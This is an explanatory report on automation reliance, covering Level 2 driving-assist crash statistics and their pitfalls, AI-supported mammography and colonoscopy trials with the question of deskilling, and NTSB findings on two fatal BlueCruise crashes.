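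A tenth is a realistic figure for some cars. Cicchino cites data showing that drivers used Volvo's Pilot Assist for an average of 8% to 20% of their motorway miles, depending on the version, and a study in which the owners of 28% of the cars with Super Cruise never used it. The mileage estimates also covered all roads together, so the comparison would understate the benefit on motorways if people with partial automation do more of their driving there. IIHS is right that there is little evidence of a benefit, but the same data are weak evidence against one.

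Even an excellent partial automation system could prevent only a small share of crashes. Rear-end and unintentional lane-departure crashes on interstate highways made up 6% of US police-reported crashes in 2021, according to Cicchino, and emergency features already prevent some of these.

Later research has not settled whether partial automation reduces crashes. The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (2026) and General Motors (GM) matched records of about 12 million GM vehicles to more than 700,000 police-reported crashes. CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026) reports reductions in injury crashes ranging from 14% for lane keep assist to 57% for automatic emergency braking. These features activate when a crash is imminent, and cars without Level 2 can have them. For Super Cruise, Cicchino cites an earlier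 comparison of GM cars that found no meaningful difference in crash risk.

### Why miles per crash mislead

Manufacturers know when their systems are on, so they can report crash rates with and without them. Tesla published quarterly crash rates from 2018 to 2023. According to *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024), its revised figures for the last quarter of 2021 come to 23 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot and 66 without it, so Autopilot appears to cut the crash rate by almost two-thirds.

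Differences in road type could produce most of that gap. Until late 2022, drivers used Autopilot almost exclusively on motorways, which are safer per mile than other roads. Cicchino reports that interstates carried 26% of US traffic in 2021 but had 10% of the crashes. Suppose drivers used a system with no effect on safety for half of their interstate miles and nowhere else. It would be on for 13% of all miles and 5% of all crashes. The remaining 87% of miles would have 95% of the crashes, so the crash rate would be 2.8 times as high with the system off.

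That is close to the gap in Tesla's figures, though the match is partly coincidental, because Tesla counts only severe crashes and its owners' driving may differ from the national pattern. When Goodall adjusted earlier Tesla figures for motorway driving, the gap between the crash rates with and without Autopilot narrowed.

Comparisons with the national average also reflect other differences between cars and drivers. The average car on the road is older than one with Level 2 automation and less likely to have automatic emergency braking. Teenagers, who crash often, seldom drive expensive new cars. Cicchino's analysis accounted for the car's model year and the driver's age, unlike a simple comparison of miles per crash.

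The definition of a crash also matters, and definitions can differ widely. Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag or another active restraint deployed, while most public statistics count crashes that someone reported to the police. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined the crashes that operators of Level 4 vehicles had to report to the US government, and judged that only 22% were, or might have been, serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police.

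A company can also change the categories it compares. For the first quarter of 2021, Tesla originally reported rates equivalent to 24 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot on, 49 with only its other safety features on, and 102 with neither. In January 2023 it merged the last two categories and reported a combined rate of 102. Autopilot's apparent advantage had been about twofold over cars using only the other safety features, but was nearly fivefold over the merged category.

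Goodall found this puzzling. A Tesla turns on automatic emergency braking at the start of every drive, so the merged rate should have been much closer to 49. Tesla said it had removed duplicates and crashes in which no restraint deployed. Goodall considered other explanations, including missing data, but could not determine which was correct.

A driver who looks up, sees a stopped car and brakes too late to avoid it will usually switch the automation off a second or so before the collision. A company that counts only crashes with the system on at impact would record this as a manual crash, though the automation was driving when the danger arose. Counting every crash within, say, five seconds of a take-over would catch most of these cases, but it would also include some in which the driver had taken over for an unrelated reason. Readers therefore need to know the counting rule to interpret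 a published crash rate.

Researchers cannot use government data to correct the companies' figures. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required manufacturers to report known severe Level 2 crashes. As Goodall points out, it did not require them to report how many miles drivers drove with the automation on, so researchers cannot calculate a crash rate.

### The manufacturers' best case

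Manufacturers have a stronger argument than miles per crash, which is that people are distracted in ordinary cars too. The Volvo drivers spent 10% to 19% of their manual motorway driving on other activities. Someone who will look at a phone anyway is probably safer in a car that holds its lane and brakes for traffic. Automated speed control also tends to keep a longer gap to the car in front, and continuous steering could stop a drift before it becomes an emergency.

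Some field data support this. *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System* (LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues, 2024) reports on data that the University of Michigan and GM collected from about 8,500 customers' cars with Super Cruise. Cicchino cites earlier findings by LeBlanc's team that hard braking was less common with Super Cruise on than in manual driving under similar conditions. The cars in the IIHS crash comparison were also five to eleven years old when the comparison was published, and many newer systems monitor the driver as well as the road.

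GM announced in April 2026 that its customers had driven a billion hands-free miles. According to the company, no crash in the first 700 million was attributed to the system (Anochie, 2025, *GM Reports Strong Adoption and Zero Crashes for Super Cruise*).

The word "attributed" weakens that claim considerably. NHTSA (2022) gives a reference rate of 0.2 police-reported crashes per 100,000 miles, which would mean about 1,400 crashes in 700 million miles, or roughly 540 at the lower rate for interstates. Even if Super Cruise prevented most of these, other drivers would still have run into some of the cars. A company can also attribute almost any crash to the driver, who remains responsible under Level 2. To judge the system, researchers would need a count of every crash with it on, whoever was at fault, and the crash rate for similar cars on the same roads without it.

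In an early GM study, cars using Super Cruise sent no automatic crash notifications in 1.7 million miles. The comparison cars also sent none in their motorway driving, so the result doesn't show whether the automation helped.

### From distraction to injury

In *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026), IIHS says that looking away from the road for two seconds doubles the risk of a crash or near-crash. Suppose the activities in the Volvo trial also double the risk while they last. Over the month, group C spent about 17% of its manual driving time and 32% of its Pilot Assist driving time on them. By this rough calculation, the extra distraction would raise the crash risk by about 13%, and the automation would have to prevent about 11% of crashes to offset it.

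That seems achievable, so the distraction data alone cannot show that Level 2 makes driving more dangerous. But the doubling may not hold when a car is steering itself. Distraction could matter less while the automation is working well and far more in situations it cannot handle, so a fall in minor collisions could hide a rise in severe ones.

Nobody has yet measured that trade-off. HLDI counted claims for damage to vehicles and Cicchino counted police-reported crashes of any severity, so neither shows whether Level 2 changes the risk of injury or death. The large Michigan study did count injury crashes, but the reductions it found came from emergency features. Police reports are also a poor way to link crashes to distraction. IIHS found that drivers enrolled in safe-driving apps had used their phones in the 30 seconds before 7% to 8% of crashes, while the police recorded phone use in less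 than 1% of the same crashes.

Cameras in the car can show what the driver was doing, but studies that use them capture few crashes. NHTSA's *Naturalistic study of level 2 driving automation functions* recorded 5 minor crashes and 66 near-crashes, and found no statistical relationship between these events and whether the automation was on. The AAA Foundation's new project will have the same problem. If all 230 drivers covered 1,000 miles a month for the full 18 months, they would drive about 4 million miles. At NHTSA's reference rate, they would have about eight police-reported crashes in that distance, with the automation on in only some of them.

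## Results from clinics: detection, missed disease and loss of skill

The driving studies mostly compared people who had chosen to buy or switch on the automation with people who had not. In breast screening, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) instead assigned 105,934 women at random to screening with or without AI, at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had AI-supported screening. For the other half, two radiologists read each scan without AI, which is standard practice in Europe.

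### How the AI's score set the number of readers

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which commercial software gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were instructed to display the marks only after finishing their own reading.

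The researchers wanted the score to influence the radiologists, an effect they call "beneficial bias". Radiologists should recall fewer healthy women when they know that cancer is unlikely, and overlook fewer cancers when they know that it is more likely. But a low score could also reassure a radiologist about a scan that does contain a cancer, and in this workflow a low-scoring scan does not get a second reader.

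| | AI-supported screening | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The figures for interval cancers, sensitivity and specificity come from the trial's final results, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published in the *Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years if there is no next round. Radiologists overlooked some of these cancers, and others were invisible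 or absent at the time of the scan.

The trial mainly aimed to show that AI-supported screening did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore narrowly met its aim but did not establish a reduction, although Allegretto reports one in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. The reduction in workload is much more certain. Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings.

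The rise in sensitivity probably overstates how many dangerous misses the AI prevented. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have surfaced within two years, the two numbers should have been similar. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a range of uncertainty for the fall in interval cancers, and even the most favourable end of that range amounts to only about 37 fewer.

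Chance may explain part of the gap. The rest would be cancers that would have surfaced later, which are worth finding early, or cancers that would never have harmed the patient (overdiagnosis). Hernström and colleagues found that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which favours early detection over overdiagnosis as the explanation. But *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

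### A better total with more misses of one kind

MASAI compared two whole workflows. In the AI workflow, the number of readers changed, and radiologists knew the risk score and could consult the AI's marks. The trial cannot separate the effects of these changes. It also cannot show how radiologists respond when the AI misses a cancer, which the experiment by Taib and colleagues could.

MASAI's good result does not rule out harm in these cases. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* gives Norwegian results for the software version used in MASAI. That version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of cancers found at screening and 45.0% of interval cancers. If the same proportions held for the women in MASAI whose scans were read by two readers without AI, about 270 of their 355 cancers would have scored 10 and about 85 would have scored less.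 The figures in the last column below are invented, except for the total.

| AI score | Cancers | Interval cancers, two readers without AI | Interval cancers with AI, invented split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 270 | 42 | 14 |
| 1 to 9 | 85 | 51 | 68 |
| All | 355 | 93 | 82 |

In this example, radiologists without AI find 34 of the 85 lower-scoring cancers and radiologists with AI find only 17. Screening with AI still does better overall because it prevents more misses among the cancers that score 10. The published interval cancer rate would be the same if radiologists with AI had missed no additional low-scoring cancers, so we can't use it to determine whether they did.

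A score of 10 doesn't always mean that the AI has found the cancer. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed scans from 46 women who later had interval cancers. The AI marked the cancer in 35% of cases and a different location in 24%. The radiologists judged that 41% of the scans showed no sign of cancer, so even a perfect reader could not have prevented every interval cancer.

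AI assistance may have changed which cancers radiologists missed in MASAI. Radiologists in the AI group found more cancers of most types than those in the control group, but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 compared with 40). Lobular cancers can be subtle on a mammogram and more often appear between screening rounds. A Spanish study cited by Hernström and colleagues found the same pattern in small numbers. But chance could explain the difference in MASAI, and another study did not find that the AI tends to give lobular cancers low scores.

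AI may also perform worse in particular groups of patients. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* covers women with earlier breast surgery or metal clips left by a biopsy. Of 18 interval cancers in these women, the AI gave the scan a low score or marked the wrong place in 15. Radiologists had missed all 18, so the AI would have caught few of the cancers they missed, but the figure doesn't measure how often it fails in such women generally.

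Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told Allegretto that the team is now running the AI on the scans that radiologists originally read without it. Because the two groups should contain similar cancers, this will show how many low-scoring cancers each workflow found. If the AI group found fewer, the cause could be the lack of a second reader or a low score that falsely reassured the first. The comparison will be easier to interpret for scans that scored 10, because they had two readers in both groups.

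### General radiologists and specialists

Other trials have used AI differently. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the ScreenTrustCAD trial replaced one of two radiologists with AI and found about as many cancers. In South Korea, where one radiologist reads each scan, detection rose from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 with AI support. The review averages the results of these trials and MASAI but advises against using the average, because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

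In July 2026 the journal *Radiology* published a study of an AI workflow used by 60 general radiologists and 35 breast-imaging specialists. Hall reports in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (2026) that general radiologists' detection rate rose from 3.76 to 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations with AI. The specialists' rate with AI was 4.76, which was not significantly different from their rate without it. General radiologists read about 70% of screening mammograms in the United States, so the gain could reach many women. The general radiologists' recall rate also rose, from 9.1% to 10.4%, which is about 11 extra recalls for each extra cancer found.

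The AI may not have made the general radiologists as good as specialists. If the AI flagged a scan as suspicious and the radiologist did not recall the woman, a breast-imaging expert reviewed the scan. These experts may therefore have found some of the additional cancers. The radiologists also knew about this second check, which may have changed whom they recalled.

The comparison was also not randomised. *Multistage AI-driven workflow improves general radiologist screening mammography performance*, a conference abstract that appears to describe the same study, compares scans from September 2021 to May 2022 with scans from August to December 2022. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients but had no data on interval cancers, so they could not count the cancers that radiologists missed. The lead author works for DeepHealth, which sells the software.

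The result seems to contradict the experiment by Taib and colleagues, which the same journal had published a week earlier. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Pesapane attributes the difference to the person reading alongside the AI. A simpler explanation is that the fall in sensitivity that Taib and colleagues found applied only to cancers the AI had missed, while the new study counted all cancers. Pesapane also notes that US hospitals widely adopted an older generation of detection software, and that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to show the expected benefit.

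### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can draw a box around a suspected growth on the live video. Doctors' performance is usually measured by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

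In randomised trials, AI generally improves detection during colonoscopy. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites an analysis of 44 trials in which the detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. *Polyp detection with colonoscopy assisted by the GI Genius* (Seager, Sharp and colleagues) reports an average of 1.56 adenomas per examination with AI and 1.21 without in 12 English hospitals.

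Many of the extra growths are tiny, though. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a trial at centres with high detection rates, AI did not increase detection of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer. No randomised trial has yet shown that using AI leads to fewer bowel cancers or deaths, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*.

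Those trials measured what doctors find when using AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who regularly use AI perform without it. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021, after which it switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

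The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points, from 28.4% to 22.4%, though the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after, so the growths they missed were probably mostly small.

### Whether AI caused the fall

The four centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani suggested that the heavier workload alone might have led tired or hurried doctors to find fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues explain that the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and they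 accept that this may have affected the result.

Zhou points out that the study had no data on withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out. Such data would help to test Osmani's suggestion.

The second group also included more men and more patients who had sedation, and Budzyń and colleagues argue that both changes should have raised detection. But the patients were also slightly younger, which would tend to lower it, since doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. However, they adjusted for age only in those two bands and did not know why 37% of the patients had needed a colonoscopy.

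The centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls. UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* takes this to mean that the best performers lost the most. Budzyń and colleagues mention that the pattern could also arise because a centre that has an unusually good quarter tends to return to its normal level anyway.

Results from the days when AI was on also complicate the interpretation, because the detection rate was 25.3%, no better than the 28.4% before AI arrived. In an earlier randomised trial, the same device had raised detection by about a fifth, and an equal gain here would have brought the rate to about 34%. If AI had worsened doctors' performance only when it was off, detection should have improved on the days when it was on. Something seems to have lowered detection on both kinds of day, possibly a change in patients or workload. AI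 could also have lowered it by making doctors less thorough in exposing the bowel wall, because it cannot mark a growth that never appears on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that AI lowered the doctors' unaided performance, and that the same may have happened in randomised trials whose doctors worked both with and without it. If so, those trials would exaggerate the benefit of AI. The idea is worth testing, but it assumes that AI caused the fall in Poland.

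The study lasted a few months. According to the paper, experienced doctors' skills would hardly change by themselves in that time, so the passage of time is an unlikely cause. Osmani doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill so fast, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

In December 2025 the same journal printed letters about the study, including *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had meant to generate a hypothesis rather than settle the question, and called for rigorous trials.

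### Later studies that found no loss

Two later studies followed doctors for longer. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese hospital that installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it and after it was removed. The Norwegian study counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm instead of patients with an adenoma.

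| Study | Doctors | Unaided work measured | Detection without AI, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | On AI-free days, within about three months | 28.4%, then 22.4% |
| Okumura and colleagues | Novices excluded | In AI-free rooms, over three years | No decline |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | After AI was removed | 28.3%, then 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 less experienced | After AI was removed | 31.9%, then 36.3% |

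In the Japanese study, doctors who already had high detection rates improved even without AI, and the others stayed about the same. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, welcomed the result but noted that the study covered only one centre and that some of its authors had developed the AI.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that in the same data doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without AI but only 16 in an equal number of examinations with it. They suggested that AI may draw attention to trivial growths and away from serious ones.

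In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answered that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large for AI to make much difference, and that the patients probably differed in ways the study had not measured. This is plausible, but it weakens their own result, because patient differences large enough to double the number of cancers would also make other comparisons between the rooms less reliable.

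The Norwegian study gives better evidence because each doctor worked in all three conditions, but it does not rule out a real loss of skill. Its result for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, and several may have paid it too little attention to become dependent on it. The study's measure also ignores polyps under 5 mm, so it could miss a decline in finding small adenomas, which is probably where the Polish decline occurred.

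Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the findings differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore disappear once doctors have worked without AI for a while. The evidence so far does not show that AI has caused lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy, but it is too weak to rule out a modest loss while doctors alternate between working with and without AI.

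### Doctors who learn with the AI on

None of these studies followed people who had used AI from their first day. The less experienced Norwegian doctors had each performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, and three of them performed 25 or fewer after the AI was gone. They also gained experience during the study, which could have hidden a harmful effect of AI.

A trainee who learns with AI may improve every month and still end up less skilled than they would have been without it. Comparing trainees with their own earlier performance cannot reveal this. Researchers would have to assign some trainees to learn with AI and others without it, then test both groups unaided.

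Early evidence on training with AI is mixed. The Japanese researchers cite a 2025 retrospective study by Orzeszko and colleagues, which found that using AI in initial training improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. The AI's boxes could give beginners instant feedback by showing them what a flat adenoma looks like. In another of the December letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov warned that trainees might instead learn to look for the boxes. They cited an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the video when AI was on.

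Less experienced doctors were also the ones who gained from AI in Norway, where their detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they used it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore recommend giving trainees AI first. This would help the trainees' current patients, but it would also concentrate AI use among the doctors who have had the least chance to learn without it.

### Lost skill or less effort

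A doctor who finds fewer adenomas without AI may have become worse at recognising them, or may just be searching less carefully. Only the first is deskilling in the strict sense. A doctor who has lost skill should regain it with practice, whereas one who has become less careful might recover as soon as they concentrate.

Van de Sande and colleagues describe a third possibility, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who trust AI to spot growths may give more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They consider this safe if hospitals preserve the abilities that staff need when the AI is absent or wrong. This is plausible, but the Polish figures show no sign of a benefit, since doctors found no more adenomas on AI days than they had before AI.

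Budzyń and colleagues want randomised crossover trials in which doctors would work for periods with and without AI. These trials could show whether exposure to AI lowers unaided performance, but researchers would need more measurements to find out why. They could randomly assign doctors to several months with or without AI, then switch it off for everyone. They could then record withdrawal times and eye movements, and have a second doctor immediately re-examine some patients to count what the first had missed.

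Researchers could also show doctors recorded videos containing known adenomas and ask them to search as carefully as they can. Doctors who had only reduced their effort would do well on the videos despite inspecting patients less thoroughly, while those who had lost skill would do badly on both. Repeating the tests after several weeks without AI would show whether the loss lasted.

### When the AI is unavailable

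A decline in a doctor's own ability matters mainly for the cases the AI misses, but it affects every patient when the AI is unavailable. Catherine Menon, another researcher quoted by Science Media Centre, gave cyber-attacks and compromised IT systems as examples of what could make the AI unavailable.

A short interruption in AI assistance may do little harm. If the whole Polish decline were real and due to AI, doctors working without it would find adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000. A clinic that performs 1,000 colonoscopies a year and loses its AI for a week would miss adenomas in about one additional patient, and it could avoid this by postponing the appointments. In a three-month outage, the number would be about 15. Some hospital work, such as reading an emergency brain scan, can't be postponed.

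A screening programme can also lose the capacity to work without AI even if its radiologists keep their skills. In MASAI, software failures left 342 examinations without an AI analysis, so radiologists read them using the standard procedure. This was easy because the hospitals were still reading half of the trial's scans that way. If a programme switched entirely to the AI workflow and the software then failed, returning to two readers for every scan would require about 79% more readings. A programme that employed fewer radiologists because AI had reduced the number of readings could not do this quickly.

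The Polish doctors knew which days they were working without AI, but radiologists have no reason to search harder or ask for a second reader if their software stops detecting some cancers while still displaying scores as usual.

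## Investigations of crashes and false alarms

Accident investigators use recordings, wreckage and interviews to work out how a single failure happened. Trials and field studies, which count results across many people, usually cannot explain individual cases. The NTSB's report on the two BlueCruise crashes is unusually detailed. The crashes happened eight days apart in early 2024 and killed three people. In each, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary car on a motorway at night.

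### San Antonio: following directions to a charger

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February, a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford home to Houston and following the car's directions to a charging station. A Honda CR-V was stopped ahead of him in the centre lane. The road was straight, dry and lit. The Honda was in view for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed of 74.7 mph, which was above the 70 mph limit. Police later found the Honda's hazard lights flashing, and a stretched bulb filament indicated that a brake or parking light had been on at impact.

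The Ford's driver monitoring system uses a camera on the steering column and software that estimates where the driver is looking. It had alerted him to look at the road twice, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds. The camera also recorded his gaze in the last five seconds. The distances in the table are calculated from the car's speed.

| Seconds before impact | Where the driver looked | Distance to the Honda at the start |
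|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Touchscreen | 167 m |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 120 m |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Touchscreen | 107 m |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 53 m |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Touchscreen | 40 m |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 7 m |

Neither the driver nor the car braked or swerved. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

His first glance at the road in those five seconds came at 120 metres. If he had recognised the danger at once, taken 1.5 seconds to react and braked as hard as the tyres allowed, he would have stopped with about 10 metres to spare. By the second glance he was too close to stop. But a 0.4-second glance gives a driver very little time to see that a car ahead is standing still. The NTSB cites a laboratory experiment in which people watched short clips of road scenes. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, they missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time.

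An attentive driver could have avoided the Honda. A woman driving ahead of the Ford, in a car without cruise control, had come upon the Honda in the same lane and quickly moved over. She estimated that the crash happened 5 to 15 seconds later.

### Philadelphia: eyes towards the windscreen

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a 23-year-old woman was driving at about 72 mph through roadworks on Interstate 95, where the limit was 45. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Prius driver was standing beside the Elantra and the Elantra driver was getting out when the crash killed both men.

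The woman had switched to hands-free mode about a minute and a half earlier. Twenty-six seconds before the crash, the car alerted her to look at the road. For the last five seconds, the monitoring system recorded her gaze as on the windscreen and rated her attentive, with high confidence. But a photograph it took two seconds before impact shows her forearms on the steering wheel and a dark, straight-edged object in her left hand, near the top of the wheel. The NTSB concluded that the object was probably a phone. Her phone records show no call or text at that moment, and investigators could not examine the phone itself for other activity.

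This car also saved a record of what its sensors detected. Two seconds before impact, they were tracking a moving vehicle 71 metres ahead and to the right, probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. For about the next second, they registered no vehicle in the lane. With 0.4 seconds left and the Elantra 15 metres away, they registered a stationary vehicle, but with a confidence of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and emergency braking required a 5. The software requested a collision warning in the final 0.2 seconds, too late to help.

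The road's shape allowed a view of at least 160 metres, which takes about five seconds to cover at 71 mph and eight at 45 mph. The Genesis may have blocked the woman's view for part of that time. The NTSB could not tell how long, because the detection record begins only two seconds before impact.

### Why several safeguards failed together

In these crashes, every layer of protection for a driver using BlueCruise failed. The driver was supposed to watch the road, the monitoring system to check that the driver was doing so, cruise control to slow for traffic, and automatic emergency braking to step in if all else failed.

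The monitoring system alerted drivers after they looked away from the road for five seconds straight, but any glance back of at least 0.2 seconds restarted the count. A driver could therefore look away about 96% of the time without triggering an alert. The man in San Antonio spent four of his last five seconds looking at the touchscreen, and the system still classified him as attentive.

Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, sets a stricter standard for its top ratings. The car must warn the driver after three seconds of looking away and also after a total of ten seconds within any 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the total. The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, though most of the looking away that triggered the first alert must have happened just before that period. A cumulative limit might have triggered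 another warning before the crash, depending on whether he looked at the road for two full seconds between the alerts, which nobody knows.

In Philadelphia the problem was where the woman was looking. The camera sat on the steering column facing her, so it could not see an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. Investigators tested this in a parked Mach-E with a man of similar height. When he looked at the top of the steering wheel, the software correctly classified his gaze as off the road, but when he looked at a phone held there, either upright or sideways, the software recorded him as looking through the windscreen. The test involved only one person and one car, but it showed that the blind spot exists.

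The car's own ability to stop depended heavily on speed.

| Speed | What happened or applied at that speed |
|---|---|
| 25 mph | Highest speed at which US government and IIHS ratings tested emergency braking for a stopped car when Ford built these vehicles |
| About 50 mph | Highest speed in Euro NCAP's equivalent test |
| 65 mph | Above this, Ford's cruise control did not slow for stationary vehicles |
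| 72.4 and 74.7 mph | Impact speeds in the two crashes |
| 80 mph | Highest speed for hands-free BlueCruise |
| 113 mph | Highest speed for BlueCruise with hands on the wheel |

The 65 mph limit was deliberate. At long range, sensors can mistake a sign, a bridge support or an overpass for a stopped car, and a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Ford therefore programmed the cruise control to ignore vehicles it had never detected moving. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system, but it did not mention this limit.

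Between 65 and 80 mph, Ford let drivers take their hands off the wheel even though the cruise control did not respond to stopped cars. Emergency braking was the only automatic protection left, and Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current radar and camera systems to detect a stationary car with enough confidence to brake at high speed in the dark. In those conditions, avoiding a stopped car depended almost entirely on the driver, and a driver who had watched the car slow smoothly behind moving traffic for thousands of miles had no obvious way to learn this.

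The layers' failures were also linked. High speed disabled the cruise control's response, made emergency braking less likely and left the driver less time to react. Relying on the car made the driver less likely to be watching the road when a reaction was needed. Multiplying the layers' failure rates would therefore underestimate the risk, as it did with the radiologist and the AI.

### Alcohol, speed and Ford's response

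In the Philadelphia crash, the NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the 0.08 at which the state presumes impairment. The driver also tested positive for THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis. The NTSB named impairment and distraction as the probable cause, attributed the distraction to over-reliance on the automation and misuse of it, and listed speeding and Ford's speed controls as contributing factors.

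In San Antonio the impaired driver was in the stopped car, a Honda. His blood alcohol was probably above 0.3, which may explain why he had stopped in a traffic lane, though investigators could not establish the reason. Police saw no signs of intoxication in the Ford driver, so alcohol does not explain why he failed to respond to the stopped car.

Ford's statement blurs this difference. As quoted in CarPro's *NTSB Cites Driver Inattention in BlueCruise Fatal Crashes* (2026), the company called alcohol impairment "a key factor in these incidents" and said that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. It promised to seriously consider the recommendations.

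The claim about defects is largely fair, but it is a weak defence because the NTSB's main criticisms concern equipment that worked as Ford intended, including the resetting timer and the option to switch off emergency braking while using BlueCruise. The module that should have recorded what the San Antonio car detected does seem to have malfunctioned, as it saved nothing about the crash. Ford suggested a sudden loss of power, but the car's hazard lights were flashing afterwards.

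According to Shepardson, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated version of BlueCruise. Shepardson also reported that NHTSA had three investigations into the system pending in March 2026.

Lowering speed is a clearer remedy. The NTSB concluded that at 45 mph the Philadelphia car would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the force of the crash. Ford's optional speed-limiting cruise control would have helped only modestly, because drivers could set it up to 20 mph over the limit. The NTSB inferred that the feature was off because the car was traveling at 72 mph, more than 20 mph over the temporary 45 mph limit. That inference assumes the car's camera had read the temporary signs, since the car's map still listed the limit as 55 mph, which would have allowed 75 mph. The car did not record whether the feature was on or what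 limit it had detected.

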